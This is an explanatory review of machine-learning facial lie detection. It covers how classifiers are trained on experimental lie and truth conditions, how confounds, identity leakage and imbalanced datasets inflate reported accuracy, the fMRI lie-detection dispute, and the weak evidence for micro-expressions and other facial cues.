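# Lie detection from facial images: what classifiers trained on experimental conditions can and cannot show

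## How a classifier is trained to call a face truthful or deceptive

Automated facial lie detection uses software to judge from a photograph or video of someone's face whether that person is lying. The software is a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already sorted into categories and then sorts new ones. The usual argument for building one is that people are bad at detecting lies. *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average person correctly tells lies from truths about 54% of the time, which is close to chance. It reviews 81 studies of machine lie detection, which used speech and text as well as faces. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. Part of this variation comes from how researchers build and test their classifiers.

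Lying here means saying something one believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. A camera can't record that belief or aim, so researchers need another way to know which recordings contain lies. Most create the difference between lying and truth-telling by placing people in experimental conditions. A condition is the set of instructions and circumstances given to one group of participants, or to one person on some of the trials.

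In *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction*, Ngô, Wang and colleagues had 312 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam each describe two abstract scenes, one from a card the visitor already had and one the visitor had not seen in advance. The researchers labelled the description of the card a truth and the other a lie. These labels are the ground truth, meaning the independent record of whether a statement was a lie. A confound is something other than lying that differs between the lie and truth recordings and could explain a classifier's success. Improvisation is an obvious candidate here, since describing an unseen picture takes invention whether or not the speaker hopes to fool anyone.

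### From recording to prediction

In a laboratory, the participant usually sits facing a fixed camera in even light. Footage from elsewhere is messier. The Real-Life Trial collection of courtroom footage, used throughout this field, has 121 clips averaging 28 seconds, with turned heads, poor lighting and several people in the shot. Ngô and colleagues had to remove the faces of bystanding witnesses and discard five clips with no usable face. Earlier programs had relied on the face detector alone and had measured both defendants and witnesses.

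Next, software finds the face in each frame and marks its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. From these it derives features, the numbers the classifier works on. Many studies use action units, which are coded movements of one facial muscle or muscle group. Unit 1, for example, raises the inner brow, and unit 20 stretches the lips sideways. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) used OpenFace, a free program that recognises 18 units and gives each unit's presence and its intensity, from 0 to 5, in every frame. Such programs also estimate where the eyes point and how the head tilts.

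The action unit values are themselves predictions. The toolbox *Py-Feat*, whose design follows OpenFace, measures the direction of edges within the landmark region, compresses the result and feeds it to a separate small classifier for each action unit. A lie classifier that uses action units therefore depends on the output of a dozen or more other classifiers, including their mistakes. *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* compared three such programs and found that all of them performed better than chance but may not be accurate enough for some action units and some settings.

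Another popular feature is the micro-expression, a facial expression that lasts a fraction of a second and is said to reveal a concealed emotion, though this is disputed. Shen and colleagues say it lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, while some researchers allow half a second. Engineers sometimes use the term even more loosely. In *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017), Wu, Singh and colleagues trained their micro-expression detectors on four-second stretches of courtroom video and counted turning the head to the side as a micro-expression.

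The alternative is to let a neural network derive its own features from the pixels. *GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects up to 128 frames from a video and passes them in segments through a large pretrained video network, which turns each segment into 768 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers represent, so they may reflect a movement at the corner of the mouth or the lamp behind the speaker. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the frames with the strongest or most fleeting action units, as theories of deception would suggest. Evenly spaced frames did clearly better on one dataset and about as well on the other.

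A still image can show the position of the brows and lips at one instant, the direction of the gaze and the angle of the head, as well as the person's age, skin and hair, and the room. It cannot show how often the person blinks or how long an expression lasts. A single frame therefore misses the difference that Shen and colleagues found in game-show footage, where the sideways stretch of the lips lasted a median of 12 frames (400 milliseconds) in truthful answers and 8 frames (267 milliseconds) in lies. Even a plain movement can be hard to see in a still. Wu and colleagues print a photograph in which the raised eyebrows are hard to notice, then the same photograph as the last of a sequence, where the movement is easy to spot because the sequence also shows that person's brows at rest.

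Then come the labels, and their origins differ more than the common format of "deceptive" and "truthful" suggests. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, the report of an open competition in deception detection, describe several of the standard datasets:

- Real-Life Trial takes its labels from judicial outcomes: a guilty verdict, an acquittal or an exoneration.
- In Bag-of-Lies, 35 participants described pictures and chose for each one whether to lie.
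- For the Miami University database, 80 participants described people they liked and disliked, twice honestly and twice with the feeling reversed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a test of large language models as lie detectors, classes this as instructed deception.
- Box of Lies consists of a bluffing game between a television host and his guests.

Shen and colleagues used polygraph results to decide which of their contestants' answers counted as lies. The contestants had answered the same questions in a polygraph examination before the show. A label normally covers a whole clip, although any sign of deception might last only a second.

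During training, the program repeatedly gives each clip a score, compares the score with the clip's label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the difference. Any regularity that separates clips labeled truthful from clips labeled deceptive will reduce this error, and the procedure has no way to favor regularities related to deceit. A threshold then converts each score into an answer. In the competition, a score of 0.5 or more counts as deceptive.

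Researchers test the trained classifier on clips they kept out of training. Because the datasets are small, they often rotate which clips they hold out. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the clips into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In leave-one-out testing, they hold out a single clip each time.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a classifier receives 100 clips, of which 40 are lies. The figures are invented.

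| | Labelled a lie | Labelled truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Truthful statements | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| All clips | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the classifier labels correctly, here 24 plus 45 out of 100, or 69%. Sensitivity is the share of lies that it labels as lies, 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of truthful statements that it labels as truthful, 45 of 60, or 75%. Moving the threshold to raise sensitivity tends to lower specificity, and vice versa, so researchers often also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful statement, and guessing yields 50%. Wu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the area under a different curve, so their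 0.877 can't be compared with AUCs from other studies. The base rate, the share of lies among the clips, is 40% in this table, but a queue of real travellers would have its own base rate.

The majority-class rate is the accuracy obtained by giving every case the more common label. In the table it is 60%, so the classifier's 69% is nine points better than labeling every case "truthful". The rate is much higher in some datasets. In Box of Lies, 862 of the 1,049 utterances are deceptive, so labeling every utterance a lie would be 82% accurate. In *MuDD*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had each of 130 students secretly pick a number from one to ten and then deny having picked each number in turn, over two rounds. Each student therefore told 2 lies and 18 truths, which makes the majority-class rate 90%.

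Some published systems are no more accurate than always answering "truthful". Zhang and colleagues tested nine earlier methods on MDPE, a large set of Chinese interviews, and three of them scored exactly 60% accuracy with an F1 score of zero. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged clips that really are lies, and it is zero when a classifier catches no lies. In effect, those three labelled every clip truthful. The new system reached 63%. On a second Chinese dataset, SEUMLD, where about 66% of the clips are truthful, it reached 64%, less than always answering "truthful" would have scored. Its AUC of 59% there suggests that it could distinguish lies from truths, but only weakly.

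In the fear study, Shen and colleagues classified single frames, which gave them 53,786 examples from 16 contestants. They tested on four contestants kept out of training and report accuracies of 85% to 87%, which they compare with the 54% that people achieve. But only 690 of the 10,832 test frames came from lies, so answering "truthful" every time would have scored 94%. The researchers had also added synthetic lying frames to reduce the imbalance. If this also doubled the number of lying frames in the test set, answering "truthful" every time would still have scored 88%. Their table reports kappa values between 0.01 and 0.08, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

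### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

A classifier can also score well above the majority-class rate without detecting any sign of lying. Suppose a defendant appears in ten courtroom clips, all labelled deceptive because the jury convicted her, and nine are used for training and one for testing. The classifier can label the test clip correctly just by matching her face, her blouse or the wood panelling. Wu and colleagues warned that a lie detector trained on the Real-Life Trial dataset could degenerate into re-identifying people, because they counted only 58 people in it and the same person is often deceptive in every clip or truthful in every clip.

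Classifiers learn to rely on a person's identity without being instructed to. *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2022) examines deepfake detectors, which label faces "real" or "fake". Its experiments froze the features inside trained detectors and showed that a simple add-on could use them to identify the person in the picture, although the detectors had been trained without names. This identity information helped on the dataset used to train the detectors but tended to cause errors on others. Replacing pixels with action units does not remove the problem, because people differ in how they habitually move their faces. *Video-Based Stress Detection through Deep Learning* describes an experiment that used action units to detect stress in five people. Accuracy reached 91% when the classifier had trained on the person being tested and 74% when it had not.

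The remedy is a person-held-out test, in which no one in the test data also appears in the training data. Ngô and colleagues ran this test on an earlier method. Its developers had left out one clip at a time and reported 71% and 74% on Real-Life Trial for two types of classifier. When Ngô and colleagues left out whole people instead, the method scored 50% and 56%, which is close to guessing. They had also rebuilt the method and cleaned the clips, so overlapping speakers may not explain the whole drop. Their own system, which separates expression and head position from the shape and colouring of the face before classifying, scored 68%.

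Zhang and colleagues still used the weaker test in 2026. Their system's highest reported accuracy, 93% on Real-Life Trial, comes from leaving out one clip at a time from a set of 121 clips and 56 speakers, so the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data. The system includes a component that penalises the network for encoding who is speaking, but this test cannot show whether that component worked.

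Datasets can also be designed so that recognizing a person doesn't help predict the label. In one dataset, visitors to a museum in Amsterdam each told one truth and one lie. Ngô and colleagues tried five automatic methods on these recordings, testing them on people who were not in the training data, and the methods scored between 47% and 55%. Human judges, who also had the sound, scored 52%.

### The typical study

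A 2024 review of twenty-eight studies of facial lie detection found that the lies were mainly about facts rather than feelings, whether the liar had much or little to lose. The features and the ways of measuring them varied widely. The average dataset contained 52 people, so a ten-fold test with people held out would have about five people to test on in each round. Average accuracy ranged from 62% to 73%, depending on the type of classifier. Jiang and colleagues report nearly the same range, 63% to 73%, for published work on detection without physical sensors, and they attribute the modest accuracy partly to visual cues that differ from person to person.

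These studies most often cite the leakage hypothesis, which holds that emotions a liar tries to hide show on the face. Many give little theoretical reason for the features they chose. The reviewers wanted to pool the results statistically but could not, because the studies did not report the four counts in the middle of a table like the one above. Without those counts, a reader cannot calculate sensitivity or specificity, or tell whether 70% accuracy reflects some skill or a lopsided dataset.

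A careful study can avoid these problems by balancing its clips, testing on people excluded from training, and publishing its counts. Its accuracy is then a fair measure of how often the classifier's answer agrees with the label. But the label records which condition a clip came from: the card or the unseen scene, the honest description or the reversed one. Testing on new people doesn't remove a confound that affects everyone in a condition alike, so predicting their labels accurately doesn't establish what the classifier has learned to detect.

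## Why telling two instructions apart is not the same as detecting lies

The score of a classifier trained on a deception experiment estimates P(lie condition | x), the share of recordings with facial measurements like x that come from the lie condition. An interviewer facing a suspect needs P(lying | x), the probability that this person is lying. The two probabilities are identical within the experiment because the researchers labeled every recording from the lie condition a lie.

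To call the score a measure of lying takes three further steps:

- The difference between the two sets of faces comes from lying, and not from something that accompanied lying in that experiment.
- The same difference appears in lies that nobody asked for.
- It also appears outside the laboratory, with other people, other questions and far more to lose.

Testing a classifier on people excluded from its training data establishes none of these. Most deception studies have relied on the experimenter telling participants to deceive, as Wu, Huang and colleagues noted in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* (2022). Someone who lies on request doesn't have to decide whether lying is worth it, and *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* treats this difference as the main limitation of such work.

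Suppose fifty people write a page about a holiday they took, and fifty write a page about a holiday they make up. Researchers then film each person reading the page aloud to a listener who knows which kind it is, so nobody is lying. People reading about a real holiday may smile at a memory or look up from the paper, while people reading fiction may keep their eyes on the text. If such differences are regular enough, a classifier trained on the videos will sort new readers with, say, 75% accuracy. If the researchers rename the two folders of video from "memory" and "invention" to "truthful" and "deceptive", training will produce the same classifier with the same accuracy, because the videos haven't changed. A paper could then report the 75% as accuracy in detecting deception.

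A third group would help test whether the classifier responds to deceit. These people would also read invented pages, but they would be lying, because they would try to make listeners who don't know the pages are invented believe them. If the classifier can tell this group from the people reading open fiction, it has picked up something that invention alone does not explain. If it can't, the 75% result is no evidence that it responds to deceit.

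### What else differs between the conditions

Invention is only one possible difference between a lie condition and a truth condition. Each of the causes below could produce a high score by itself, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can check.

| Rival cause | If it explains the classifier's success |
|---|---|
| Mental effort: a false answer takes more work than a true one | The classifier also flags truthful people struggling with a hard question, and misses easy lies |
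| Arousal: the liars are more nervous or excited | It flags nervous truthful people, and does worse when liars think nobody can catch them |
| Invented against remembered content | It flags people telling open fiction, and misses lies built from real memories |
| Rehearsal: participants practised one kind of statement more | Its accuracy falls when they practise both kinds equally |
| Order: the lies came later, or earlier, in the session | It separates early from late recordings even when all of them are truthful |
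| Obedience: only the lie condition carries an odd instruction | It flags people following some other odd instruction, and misses lies people choose to tell |

Several causes often act together. The museum visitors in Amsterdam who had to improvise probably had to think harder as well.

Effort and arousal need more care than the rest, because lying is also supposed to show through them. According to the theories set out in *Nonverbal cues to deception*, liars differ visibly from truth-tellers in emotion, mental load and how hard they try to control their behaviour. A program that detects effort could therefore detect lying indirectly, but an indirect signal is good enough only where its other causes are rare. *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone. The test works very well in the general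 population but poorly among patients with certain cancers, which raise the same hormone. Effort and arousal have other common causes under questioning, because truthful witnesses strain to remember dates and innocent suspects are frightened.

### The dispute over brain scans

The argument is clearest in the dispute over lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are more active. In 2006 two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, began selling the service, and No Lie MRI advertised an accuracy of over 90%. In *The Use of fMRI in Lie Detection*, based on a February 2007 talk, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher reviewed the three published studies that had tried to classify individual people.

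Kanwisher had once used a scanner to tell whether volunteers were picturing a face or a place. She could do so on 83% of trials from the activity of two brain regions. But she had chosen cooperative volunteers who were good at mental imagery, and she knew that every trial contained one or the other. She thought the lie-detection studies were similarly constrained. She also objected to calling what they measured a lie, because participants who give a false answer at a researcher's request are following instructions. She called such an answer an "instructed falsehood".

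Her most damaging criticism concerns the card task in Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005), *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*. Each participant received an envelope holding $20 and two playing cards, the five of clubs and the seven of spades. In the scanner, participants had to admit to having one card and deny having the other, and could supposedly keep the money only by concealing which card they were lying about. Of the 432 displays, 192 showed just the back of a card. The other 240 showed a card's face, and participants pressed "yes" or "no" to say whether that card had been in the envelope. The assigned answer was "yes" for only 24 of these displays and "no" for the other 216, which included the 24 lies.

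Participants in this task press "no" repeatedly while watching for the one card that needs a "yes". As Kanwisher pointed out, the scans labelled "truth" therefore show a person spotting a rare target, and a classifier that separates them from the "lie" scans may have learned only to detect that. The study's results fit her reading. Participants took an average of 806 milliseconds to give the truthful "yes" and 717 to lie. Eleven of the 22 people in the main analysis said they had deliberately concentrated on the truth card. Several brain regions were more active for these truths than for lies, and none was significantly more active for lies.

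Langleben and colleagues had recognised this difficulty. In earlier deception tasks, including their own from 2002, the lie card had stood out more than the truthful one, so they redesigned the task to make the truthful card at least as conspicuous. Much of the activity that researchers had attributed to lying then appeared during truthful answers instead. The classifier still labelled 78% of single answers correctly, and 76.5% in four additional participants. Davatzikos and colleagues reanalysed the same scans with a more flexible method in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods* (2005) and reached 88% accuracy in people left out of training. The scans still had the same imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers, which a better algorithm can exploit more fully but cannot remove.

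Other experiments found brain activity associated with lying even when participants were not lying. In 2012 the psychologist Matthias Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any picture appeared, without answering any questions. The memorised items still produced extra activity in the prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. Hakun and colleagues studied only three people and found extra prefrontal and parietal activity for a number each person had secretly picked, whether they denied picking it or merely looked at it. In *Being asked to tell an unpleasant truth about another person*, participants showed more activity in the insula and inferior frontal cortex when they told socially awkward truths about other people than when they told simple ones.

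Activity in a brain region would prove that someone is lying only if nothing except lying produced it. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* argues that we cannot validly infer a lie from fMRI activity, because a region takes part in many mental processes and a process involves many regions. Likewise, a facial movement would prove that someone is lying only if nothing except lying produced it.

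### Picking the lie out of a pair

*Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports the highest accuracy Kanwisher examined. Each participant "stole" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then, in the scanner, denied having taken either. One set of denials was therefore false and the other true. The method identified the stolen object for 93% of the 30 people on whom the researchers developed it, and for 90% of 31 others they tested afterward. Kanwisher replied that this was not really lie detection. The researchers always knew that one of the two sets was false, so the method only had to identify which one, not determine whether a person was lying.

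To calculate how much this helps, suppose a method gives every answer a score, and that the scores for lies and for truths follow bell curves with the same spread, with lies scoring one standard deviation higher on average. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average.

When lies and truths are equally common, the best cut-off for judging a single answer is halfway between the two average scores, half a standard deviation from each. The judgement is then correct with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. Choosing between a lie and a truth only requires picking the higher score. The gap between the two scores averages one standard deviation and, if the scores vary independently, has a spread of √2 standard deviations, so the choice is correct with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Accuracy is seven points higher even though the scores are no more informative.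 On the same assumptions, 90% correct on pairs corresponds to about 82% on single answers.

The advantage of comparing two answers from the same person grows when people differ in their usual scores. Suppose these vary from person to person by a further standard deviation. Choosing between two answers from the same person is still 76% accurate, because that person's usual level affects both scores equally. Accuracy drops to about 64% when single answers are judged with one cut-off for everybody. This problem is likely to arise with faces, since some people's brows sit high or move a lot whatever they are saying.

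Langleben and colleagues reported both kinds of figure for the same scans. Their classifier was right about 78% of single answers, and its AUC, which also compares a lie with a truth, was 85%. The calculation above would convert that AUC to about 77% accuracy on single answers, close to the reported 78%.

In a later study (2009), Kozel's group tried the harder task with people whose lies the method had already identified in one mock crime. In a second mock crime, some participants committed the crime, others did not, and everyone denied it. The method classed all of the guilty participants and 67% of the innocent ones as lying.

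When each person in a facial study records one lie and one truth, the program can either label each clip on its own or pick the likelier lie from a pair. The study's accuracy means little until the reader knows which one the program did.

### What the experiments have in their favour

Langleben (2008), in *Detection of deception with fMRI*, conceded that experiments had refuted the early assumption that lying produces the extra activity whatever the task. But he argued that fMRI can only compare two states, and that lies and truths could still be told apart after the redesign because the analysis relied on the size of the difference, not its direction. This reply is weak because if lies produce more activity than truths in one version of a task and less in another, a classifier trained on one version may well mistake lies for truths and truths for lies in the other.

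A better argument for treating these experiments as studies of lying is that the participants did more than follow instructions. In the card task, they chose which card to lie about, had a reason to lie well, and faced a different researcher in the scanner room who told them to answer truthfully. Kozel's participants expected $50 if an investigator could not tell when they were lying. This is closer to lying than reading a false sentence aloud, though the participants also knew that the researchers had arranged the situation.

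Requested and spontaneous lies may also involve many of the same mental processes, since in both the speaker usually has to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and say something else. Langleben cited the left inferior frontal cortex, which was still linked with lying when a different card stood out. Controlled tests are also a reasonable place to start, because in a laboratory the researcher knows which statements are false, which is seldom possible in ordinary life. Langleben thought accuracies between 76% and just over 90% justified more extensive testing, but that it was premature to argue over whether they were good enough for a court.

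Langleben and colleagues also suspected that their 78% was an underestimate, because lies that matter more might produce larger effects. That could be right, but the truth-tellers would have more to lose as well. Kanwisher expected that anyone who believed a scan might decide their trial would be extremely anxious, whether guilty or not. She also expected guilty suspects to spoil the scan, for instance by doing mental arithmetic. In a later laboratory study, tiny movements of the fingers and toes cut accuracy from 100% to 33%.

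Letting participants choose whether to lie removes the instruction but can leave other differences in place. Lee and colleagues tested this with two games, analysing scans from 33 people. In each round, the participant saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for the participant and the other better for the partner. The partner had to choose one without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the participant sent the partner a claim about which option would earn the partner more. In the control game, the payoffs were the same, but the participant told the partner only which option they preferred. Recommending the selfish option therefore required a lie only in the deception game.

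A classifier trained on the deception game distinguished people's average "lie" scan from their average "truth" scan 78.8% of the time, in people it had not trained on. Lee and colleagues then applied it to the control game, where it distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7% of the time. The difference between the two accuracies could be due to chance. On single choices, its AUC was 56.6% in the deception game and 55.4% in the control game. It separated lies from selfish but honest choices no better than chance.

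They then tried to remove what the two games had in common. The classifier is a list of weights b, one for each small volume of the brain. Let c be the pattern of brain activity that goes with selfish choices in the control game. The correction subtracts from b a multiple of the part that points in the same direction as c:

b′ = b − k (b·c / c·c) c

Here k is a number the researchers tune until the classifier no longer predicts choices in the control game. The corrected classifier detected lies almost as well as before (AUC 56.0%) and could now separate them from honest selfish choices, with an AUC of 53.3%, which is very weak but better than chance. Some of the regions that still predicted lying, such as the superior frontal gyrus, had also appeared in earlier research on deception, which gives some support to the idea of shared processes. However, the correction removes only signals that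 also occur in the control game. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining signal may come from weighing whether a message is true, which participants had to do only in the deception game.

Honesty can take effort too. In an experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene, participants could win money by lying about their own accuracy, and the researchers classed those with improbably high scores as dishonest. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *fMRI proves honest people don’t even think about lying*, these people showed activity in control-related brain regions both when they lied and when they chose not to. A classifier trained to detect that activity could flag someone who was resisting the temptation to lie.

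### The missing theory of a unique cue

Engineers who build facial classifiers often set aside the question of mechanism. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* describes an approach of collecting as much data as possible, extracting many signals, and using machine learning to find which combinations separate the classes. This can reveal patterns that no psychologist thought to look for, but it provides no prediction of when a truthful person should show them.

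Gamer and Kristina Suchotzki, a psychologist who studies lying, criticised this approach in a 2024 article on lie detection with AI. The University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024) summarises their case. Such systems rest on the assumption that some cue, or combination of cues, is unique to deception. Researchers have not found one in decades of work, and no theory convincingly predicts that one exists. According to *Investigative Interviewing Research*, the psychology of lying has no agreed general theory. Suchotzki and Gamer add that many algorithms are opaque, so nobody can examine why a particular judgement went wrong, and that small or unrepresentative datasets can bias the results.

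They want the research to continue, and they regard whether the technology can work well enough as an empirical question. Before anyone considers using it, they ask for controlled laboratory experiments, large and diverse datasets without systematic bias, and validation on a large independent dataset. They would then restrict it to highly structured situations, such as questioning a suspect about a specific incident. A structured interview helps because it leaves fewer other explanations for a change in behaviour. They warn against mass screening, partly because it would produce many false accusations.

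Controlled experiments matter more than large independent datasets for establishing what a classifier detects, because an independent dataset can share a confound with the training data. If liars in both datasets had to improvise while truth-tellers described what they remembered, a classifier that detected only improvisation would easily pass validation.

### Controls for a convincing study

A convincing study would include people who say false things without deceiving anyone. *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* describes one way to do this. Participants drew three pictures from a set of ten and later indicated whether each picture on the screen was one of theirs. They answered honestly in some blocks, followed a rule to always give the opposite answer in others, and in the rest tried to mislead by mixing true and false answers in a pattern of their own.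 Comparing the opposite-answer blocks with the misleading ones controls for simply saying something false, but not for the work of planning a pattern, which a further condition would have to match.

The lie and truth conditions should otherwise be as alike as possible. *Sex, Lies and fMRI* avoids the flaw in the card task by balancing its 120 questions, so that lies and truths each require "yes" as often as "no". In a facial study, half the participants should lie first and half should tell the truth first. Truth-tellers should have as much time to prepare as liars, and some should have an equally demanding task. Both conditions should include invented and remembered material, with some people in the truth condition telling stories they present as fiction and some liars describing a real event but moving it to a different day.

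Fear of being caught can vary separately from lying. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, participants committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner. They believed a lie detector was on during some parts and off during others. Some brain regions were more active for false claims overall, while others responded to false claims only when participants thought the detector was on. Researchers who study faces could use the same design with a camera that participants believe is on during some parts and off during others.

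The researchers should then test the finished classifier on new people who decide for themselves whether to lie. It should classify one statement at a time, using a cut-off fixed beforehand, with no guarantee that anyone has lied. The researchers should also run it on recordings in which everybody is truthful but some people are anxious, struggling to remember or following a strange instruction, and publish how often it labels each group's statements as lies. If it flags these people much more often than relaxed truth-tellers, something other than deceit is causing the difference.

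Even a classifier that passed all this would still need a test on people with something serious at stake. For brain scans, Kanwisher said such a test would require guilty and innocent suspects in serious cases who cooperate and believe the result could count, and the researchers would eventually have to learn who was lying. She doubted that anyone could run such a study ethically, while Langleben thought it difficult but by no means impossible. Recording faces would be easier because it needs no scanner and much less cooperation, but establishing which suspects lied would be just as hard.

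## Studies of whether any facial movement is specific to lying

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed the leakage hypothesis, or leakage theory, in 1969. They argued that a liar who tries to hide guilt, disgust or the fear of being caught may still reveal it in an expression or a movement.

*Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) describes a proposed mechanism for micro-expressions. One area of the brain controls deliberate facial movements, and another controls emotional ones. When someone tries to suppress an emotion, the two areas compete for the same muscles, and the emotional expression may appear briefly as a micro-expression. Researchers first noticed micro-expressions in films of psychotherapy sessions, where a patient's face could go from smile to grimace and back within three to five frames,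 too fast to see at normal speed.

Bond and DePaulo recount in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006) that the early theory held that people control their faces better than their feet and legs, and have more reason to. If so, signs of lying would appear on the face only during brief lapses in that control.

If the theory is right, leaked expressions should be more common in lies than in truths, and more common still when the emotion is strong or the stakes are high. People who learn to spot them should also become better at catching liars. But a truthful witness who hides her anger at being doubted should also show leaked expressions, because they come from hidden emotion.

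### Micro-expressions in lies and in truths

Supporters of the theory often cite a 1988 study by Ekman, Friesen and Maureen O'Sullivan, who filmed student nurses describing their reactions to a film. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) report that the nurses who had to hide disgust could not manage a genuine smile and instead produced "masking smiles", which moved the lower face but not the upper.

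Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) point out in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that the two conditions differed in much more than honesty. The honest nurses watched a pleasant film and described it. The lying nurses watched footage of amputations and severe burns while an interviewer challenged them with questions such as "Do you think I believe you?" Either the footage or the hostile questioning could have changed their smiles.

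Later researchers counted micro-expressions directly, and Matsumoto and Hwang review four of these studies. In the first, people responded to emotional pictures with either genuine or false expressions. Only 22% of them showed any micro-expression, and micro-expressions appeared in 2% of all expressions. Other signs of the hidden emotion did leak more often when people faked an expression, which supports the theory, though faking an expression at a picture is quite different from telling a lie. In televised pleas for missing relatives, micro-expressions were rare and about equally common whether or not the speaker had killed the relative. In a study of real and feigned remorse, they appeared in fewer than 20% of accounts and did not distinguish real remorse from feigned. A fourth study found that stronger emotion did not make micro-expressions more informative.

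Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that these studies had missed micro-expressions by counting only those of 1/5 of a second or less. They argued for an upper limit of half a second, because ordinary unconcealed expressions last at least that long. They told 77 people either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it, and filmed each one beforehand at a mock security checkpoint. Participants who convinced every interviewer could earn up to $80 extra. Those who failed got no bonus and had to spend another hour on a questionnaire.

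Brief expressions of negative emotion did distinguish the 40 liars from the 37 truth-tellers when "brief" meant lasting no more than 0.4 or 0.5 seconds. Matsumoto and Hwang also tried limits of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, and they call the study exploratory. They concede that the longer limits may include expressions that nobody was concealing. The liars were also on their way to commit a theft, which could make a person uneasy even without being questioned. The result justifies repeating the experiment, but it doesn't outweigh the four earlier studies alone.

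### How much one cue can tell

Psychologists have looked for many other signs of lying besides micro-expressions. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible cues from earlier studies. Most of the cues had no detectable link with lying, and the links for the rest were generally weak. A typical cue had an effect size (d) of about 0.10, meaning that its averages for lies and truths differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

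*An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception* (Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu, 2023) lists the best-supported facial cues to lying: liars' pupils were wider, their chins more often raised, their lips more often pressed together, and their faces less pleasant. Looking away, which many people take for a sign of lying, was not a reliable cue.

In the bell-curve calculation for single answers, a difference of d gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2). A d of 0.10 therefore gives an accuracy of 52%, and the d of about 0.25 for raising the chin gives 55%.

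Even these figures may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates could have greatly inflated the reported effects. Suppose a cue's true d is 0.10 and each study compares 30 liars with 30 truth-tellers. The observed difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 0.52. About 6% of studies will reach that by chance, a few of them in the wrong direction. If journals publish only those, every published effect will be at least five times the size of the true one. To detect a d of 0.10 80% of the time, a study would need about 1,570 people in each group, whereas the average facial lie-detection dataset has 52 people in total.

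### Combining cues

A classifier can use many weak cues at once. If the cues are independent of one another, the squares of their effects add up:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Ten uncorrelated cues, each with a d of 0.25, give a combined D of 0.79 and an accuracy of 65%. Ten with a d of 0.10 give 56%. But facial movements tend to occur together, so each extra cue adds less. A broad smile, for example, lifts the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth. If every pair of the ten stronger cues correlates at 0.3 among liars and among truth-tellers, accuracy falls from 65% to 58%.

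Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers had predicted deception with formulas that combined two or more cues. The samples covered more than 9,000 people and 26,866 statements. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the truth. That figure is too high because each formula was fitted to the same statements it then classified. Hartwig and Bond applied a standard correction to estimate how the formulas would do on new statements, which lowered the correlation to 0.42, equivalent to a d of 0.93 and an accuracy of 68%.

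Hartwig and Bond's analysis is the best evidence that liars' behaviour carries more information than any single cue does. It is much weaker evidence about faces. On average, only 20% of the cues in a study were visible, while 48% concerned what people said. Accuracy did not differ significantly with the mix of cues, so visible cues may be as informative as the others, but Hartwig and Bond did not test the face separately. They also left out studies that used machine learning.

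The 68% comes from a correction formula, not from testing the equations on new people in new settings. Hartwig and Bond note that the method works only where many people have told lies and truths in similar situations and the researchers know which statements were lies. An equation fitted to such data can pick up improvisation or nervousness as easily as a facial classifier can.

The correlation between lying and the strongest single cue in each sample averaged 0.43, far above the typical correlation in the 2003 meta-analysis. But that cue was the strongest of about ten, in samples that averaged 64 people. If ten independent cues had nothing to do with lying, the strongest would still correlate with it at more than 0.2 by chance.

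### People as lie detectors

Human judges do worse than these equations. They average 54% accuracy, according to Bond and DePaulo, who pooled hundreds of studies. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, break this down into 61% for truths and 48% for lies. Judges therefore label 48% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, a gap of nine percentage points. They do better on truths because they lean towards believing people.

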